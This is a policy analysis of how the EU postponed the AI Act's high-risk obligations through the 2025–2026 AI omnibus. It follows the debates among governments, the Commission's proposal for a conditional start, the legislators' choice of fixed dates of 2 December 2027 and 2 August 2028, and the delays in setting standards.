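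Roccia reports in *A view from Brussels* that Virkkunen said at the start of July that a decision on a pause would come by late August. That same week, dozens of large European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked the Commission in an open letter for a two-year pause. On 4 July, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier publicly ruled out any pause. This is hard to reconcile with Virkkunen's promise of a decision by late August, because it left nothing to decide.

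The duties for providers of general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025 as planned, about three weeks after providers received the finished code of practice. From then on, the debate was mainly about high-risk AI systems.

Late August passed without a decision. On 7 November, Regnier said that "no formal decision has been taken at this stage" (Nolan, 2025, *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump*).

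### Governments take sides in the autumn

Poland, which no longer held the Presidency, circulated its paper on suspending fines for six to twelve months. CADE reports that Poland argued small companies might otherwise face disproportionate costs or move to countries with lighter rules. It also asked the Commission and governments to recognise alternative ways of complying where standards were missing. The proposed delay was milder than the conditional start that Standerski had wanted in June, but no quicker to arrange, because suspending fines would also have required amending the Act.

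The Danish Presidency confirmed in a note dated 23 September that the standards were late and asked all 27 governments whether this could justify a "pause". The governments were still split, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act*.

The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights group, had held a round table with regulators, campaigners and some governments the day before. Several governments there called for suspending the high-risk duties, but wanted any pause to be "limited and targeted, as opposed to open-ended". The group described a "vicious circle" in which talk of a pause leads governments to put off appointing their supervisory authorities. Two months later, the Commission cited the late appointment of those authorities as one reason for a delay.

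On 10 October, Denmark's Caroline Stage Olsen openly supported stopping the clock. She told Agence Europe that companies could not comply without guidelines and standards, and added, "It's our fault if we're not ready". Agence Europe named Denmark, Czechia, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal as supporters of pausing parts of the Act. Lithuania, Finland and Portugal had taken no recorded position in June. The list may have been incomplete, but these five countries were far from a majority, with less than a tenth of the EU's population. The Commission still seemed reluctant to reopen the Act.

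By early November the Commission was drafting changes. Nolan, relaying a Financial Times report, describes a draft with a one-year grace period for companies already using high-risk AI systems, and no fines for breaches of the transparency rules until August 2027. The draft's stated aim was to let companies adjust "without disrupting the market". In the published proposal, the Commission uses that phrase to justify extra time for marking AI-generated content, a separate duty. Either the Commission changed its plan in the two weeks before publication, or the press reports had confused the two duties.

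### The proposal of 19 November 2025

The Commission published the AI omnibus on 19 November as part of a larger package on digital law. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would start only after the Commission confirmed that companies had enough support, which might include harmonised standards, common specifications or Commission guidelines. The duties would apply six months after that decision for Annex III systems and twelve months after it for Annex I systems.

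Application was conditional on a Commission decision, but only up to a fixed date for each annex. If the Commission had not decided by 2 June 2027, the Annex III duties would start on 2 December 2027 anyway. The Annex I duties would start on 2 August 2028 if it had not decided by 2 August 2027.

If the standard for the company that sells software for screening job applications were ready and cited on 1 January 2027, and the Commission made its decision that day, the company would have to comply from 1 July 2027. If the standard were delayed until 2028 and the Commission made no decision, the company would have to comply from 2 December 2027 without the standard.

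The time limit answered the main objections to conditional application, that the rules might never apply and that companies could gain by slowing down the standards. But the proposal gave the Commission wide discretion. Because guidelines could count as support, it could have written the guidelines itself, declared them sufficient and started the countdown before any standard was finished.

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and argued there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. That is unconvincing, since governments and industry had been proposing different kinds of delay for months. Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, notes that the EU's own guidelines require an assessment when the Commission can choose between policy options. The briefing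 also gives the Commission's estimate that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million.

Business groups wanted a delay but disagreed about its form. SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the duties to wait for standards and official guidance. The telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA wanted them to start a year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe asked for fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the latest start dates under the proposal. The consumer organisation BEUC was concerned about any delay. Shortly before the proposal came out, civil-society groups and trade unions had urged the Commission not to reopen the Act.

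### Why the legislators chose fixed dates

The Telecom Council returned to digital simplification on 5 December 2025, this time in a policy debate on the main agenda. Ministers were not meant to pre-empt the negotiations on the omnibus. They welcomed the proposal, warned that simplification should not become deregulation and stressed legal certainty, according to the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 5 December 2025* (2025). That summary does not mention the AI Act's dates.

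Three days before the meeting, the Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer that it preferred one clear, fixed date to variable periods that depended on a future Commission decision. *Verslag Telecomraad* (Karremans and van Marum, 2026) records that it repeated this at the meeting, where several other governments also spoke about legal certainty for companies, including in connection with the AI proposals. The Dutch government was now objecting to how the Commission wanted to set the new dates. It had called a pause irresponsible in June 2025, but neither its statement to the Tweede Kamer nor the report of the meeting repeats that objection to a delay as such.

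The Council agreed its negotiating position on 13 March 2026. It broadly supported the proposal but replaced the variable start with fixed dates, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*. Parliament's two responsible committees did the same five days later, by 101 votes to 9 with 8 abstentions (European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*). The full Parliament followed on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. According to its press release, the fixed dates were meant "to ensure predictability and legal certainty".

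Parliament put its reason on record. The Council was less explicit, but the December debate suggests that its reason was much the same. The Dutch preference prevailed, though nothing shows that the Netherlands alone persuaded the others.

The argument for certainty was good, because under the Commission's proposal a company would have known the latest possible date but might have had only six months' notice of the actual one.

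But the legislators adopted the latest dates the Commission had proposed, so the duties will not start sooner if the standards are ready early. In the recruitment software example, job applicants would wait until 2 December 2027 for protection that could have begun on 1 July. If the standards are very late, companies will have to comply without them, as they would have under the proposal.

In recital 40 of the adopted regulation, the legislators kept most of the Commission's reasoning about late standards and late national authorities. They removed the mechanism that made the start of the duties depend on support measures being in place, and added that the Commission should have those measures in place in time, "to ensure legal certainty and to avoid further delays". The duties will now start even if the measures are not ready.

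### From agreement to law

The negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April, but a dispute about the regulated products in Annex I delayed them, according to an analysis published by Mondaq. They reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release. Many more members abstained than in March.

The Council adopted the law on 29 June, according to its *Timeline*. The Official Journal published it on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and it entered into force on 27 July. Without the amendments, the duties for Annex III systems would have started six days later.

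The procedure took about eight months from proposal to publication, compared with about seven weeks for the sustainability directive. The AI omnibus changed duties as well as dates, which gave the negotiators more to disagree about. The legislators saved some time by separating the AI rules from the rest of the digital package. White & Case notes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the proposed changes to data protection and cybersecurity law were still under negotiation.

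The new dates can be compared with the two-year delay that Czechia requested in June 2025, if that request covered every part of the Act not yet in force:

| Duties | Original start | Czech request | Commission proposal | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | No delay | No delay |
| High-risk, Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028 | 6 months after a decision, at the latest 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
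| High-risk, Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2029 | 12 months after a decision, at the latest 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

The law delays the Annex III duties by 16 months and the Annex I duties by 12. Czechia thus got two-thirds of the delay it wanted for uses such as recruitment, half for regulated products and none for general-purpose AI models.

The law also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) traces this change to the Council and Parliament. The law softens the duty to train staff in using AI and moves most AI rules for machinery into the law on machinery. Providers whose generative AI systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to mark the content their systems produce.

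### The standards after the delay

When it welcomed the agreement in May 2026, the Commission said the new timetable would help ensure that standards were in place before the duties applied (European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026)). The standards were not in place when the law took effect. White & Case wrote that many of the standards, guidelines and assessment procedures were "still being developed". The firm does not name any AI Act standard that the Commission had cited in the Official Journal.

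In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC were aiming to publish the standards in the fourth quarter of 2026. A standard published in December 2026 would leave less than a year before the Annex III duties start, and the Commission would need part of that time to assess and cite it. This is still much better than under the original timetable, but another year's delay would leave companies with the same problem they had in June 2025.

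Makers of regulated products may have to wait for a second set of documents. The legislators want the Commission to request standards or similar documents that help companies meet both the AI Act and product laws. The standards bodies are supposed to base these on AI Act standards that the Commission has already cited, so a delay to the AI Act standards would probably delay the new documents too.

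The law sets deadlines for some of the Commission's work. Guidelines for high-risk AI in regulated products are due by 1 August 2027, a year before the duties for those products begin. Guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties begin. If the Commission publishes this guidance at the deadline, providers of recruitment or credit-scoring tools will have little time to act on it.

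### How much did the June meeting matter?

There is no direct evidence that the debate of 6 June caused the proposal. In its account of the consultations behind the AI omnibus, the Commission mentions the working parties, surveys of small firms, and a call for evidence that drew 513 responses. It does not mention the ministers' meeting or the Polish Presidency's note. Niestadt cites the note, but only as a sign that simplification was a priority for recent Presidencies.

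A stronger link is that both documents tied a delay to the availability of compliance tools such as standards. But that idea came from industry, and the Commission could have taken it directly from there. The Commission was also reportedly considering a postponement before the Presidency circulated its note, and had already included a digital omnibus for the end of the year in its 2025 work programme.

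The meeting's clearest contribution was Virkkunen's public statement that late standards could justify a delay. After that, each missed deadline for the standards strengthened the case for delay. She also learned there that some governments were open to the idea, although many had not yet taken a position.

The wider campaign to reduce regulation had begun earlier. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council press release republished by the EU's diplomatic service, traces it to two 2024 reports on the European economy by Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi, and to EU leaders' call that November for a "simplification revolution". On 23 October 2025, less than four weeks before the AI proposal, EU leaders asked the Commission for more simplification, including of digital rules. By June 2026 the Commission had proposed ten omnibus packages, on subjects ranging from farming to defence.

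Companies and the United States were also pressing for changes. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) attributes the amendments to sustained industry pressure and to concerns that standards and guidance would be late. According to Nolan's account of the Financial Times report, an unnamed senior EU official said that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration about possible adjustments to the Act. This confirms that the two sides were in contact, but not that Washington obtained the delay or influenced its length.

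The late standards are the best-documented cause of the postponement. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites them, together with the late appointment of national authorities. But late standards did not by themselves require a 16-month delay. The EU could have suspended fines, as Poland suggested, or the Commission could have tried to write common specifications. Pressure to lighten the burden on business probably helps explain why the EU moved the dates instead.
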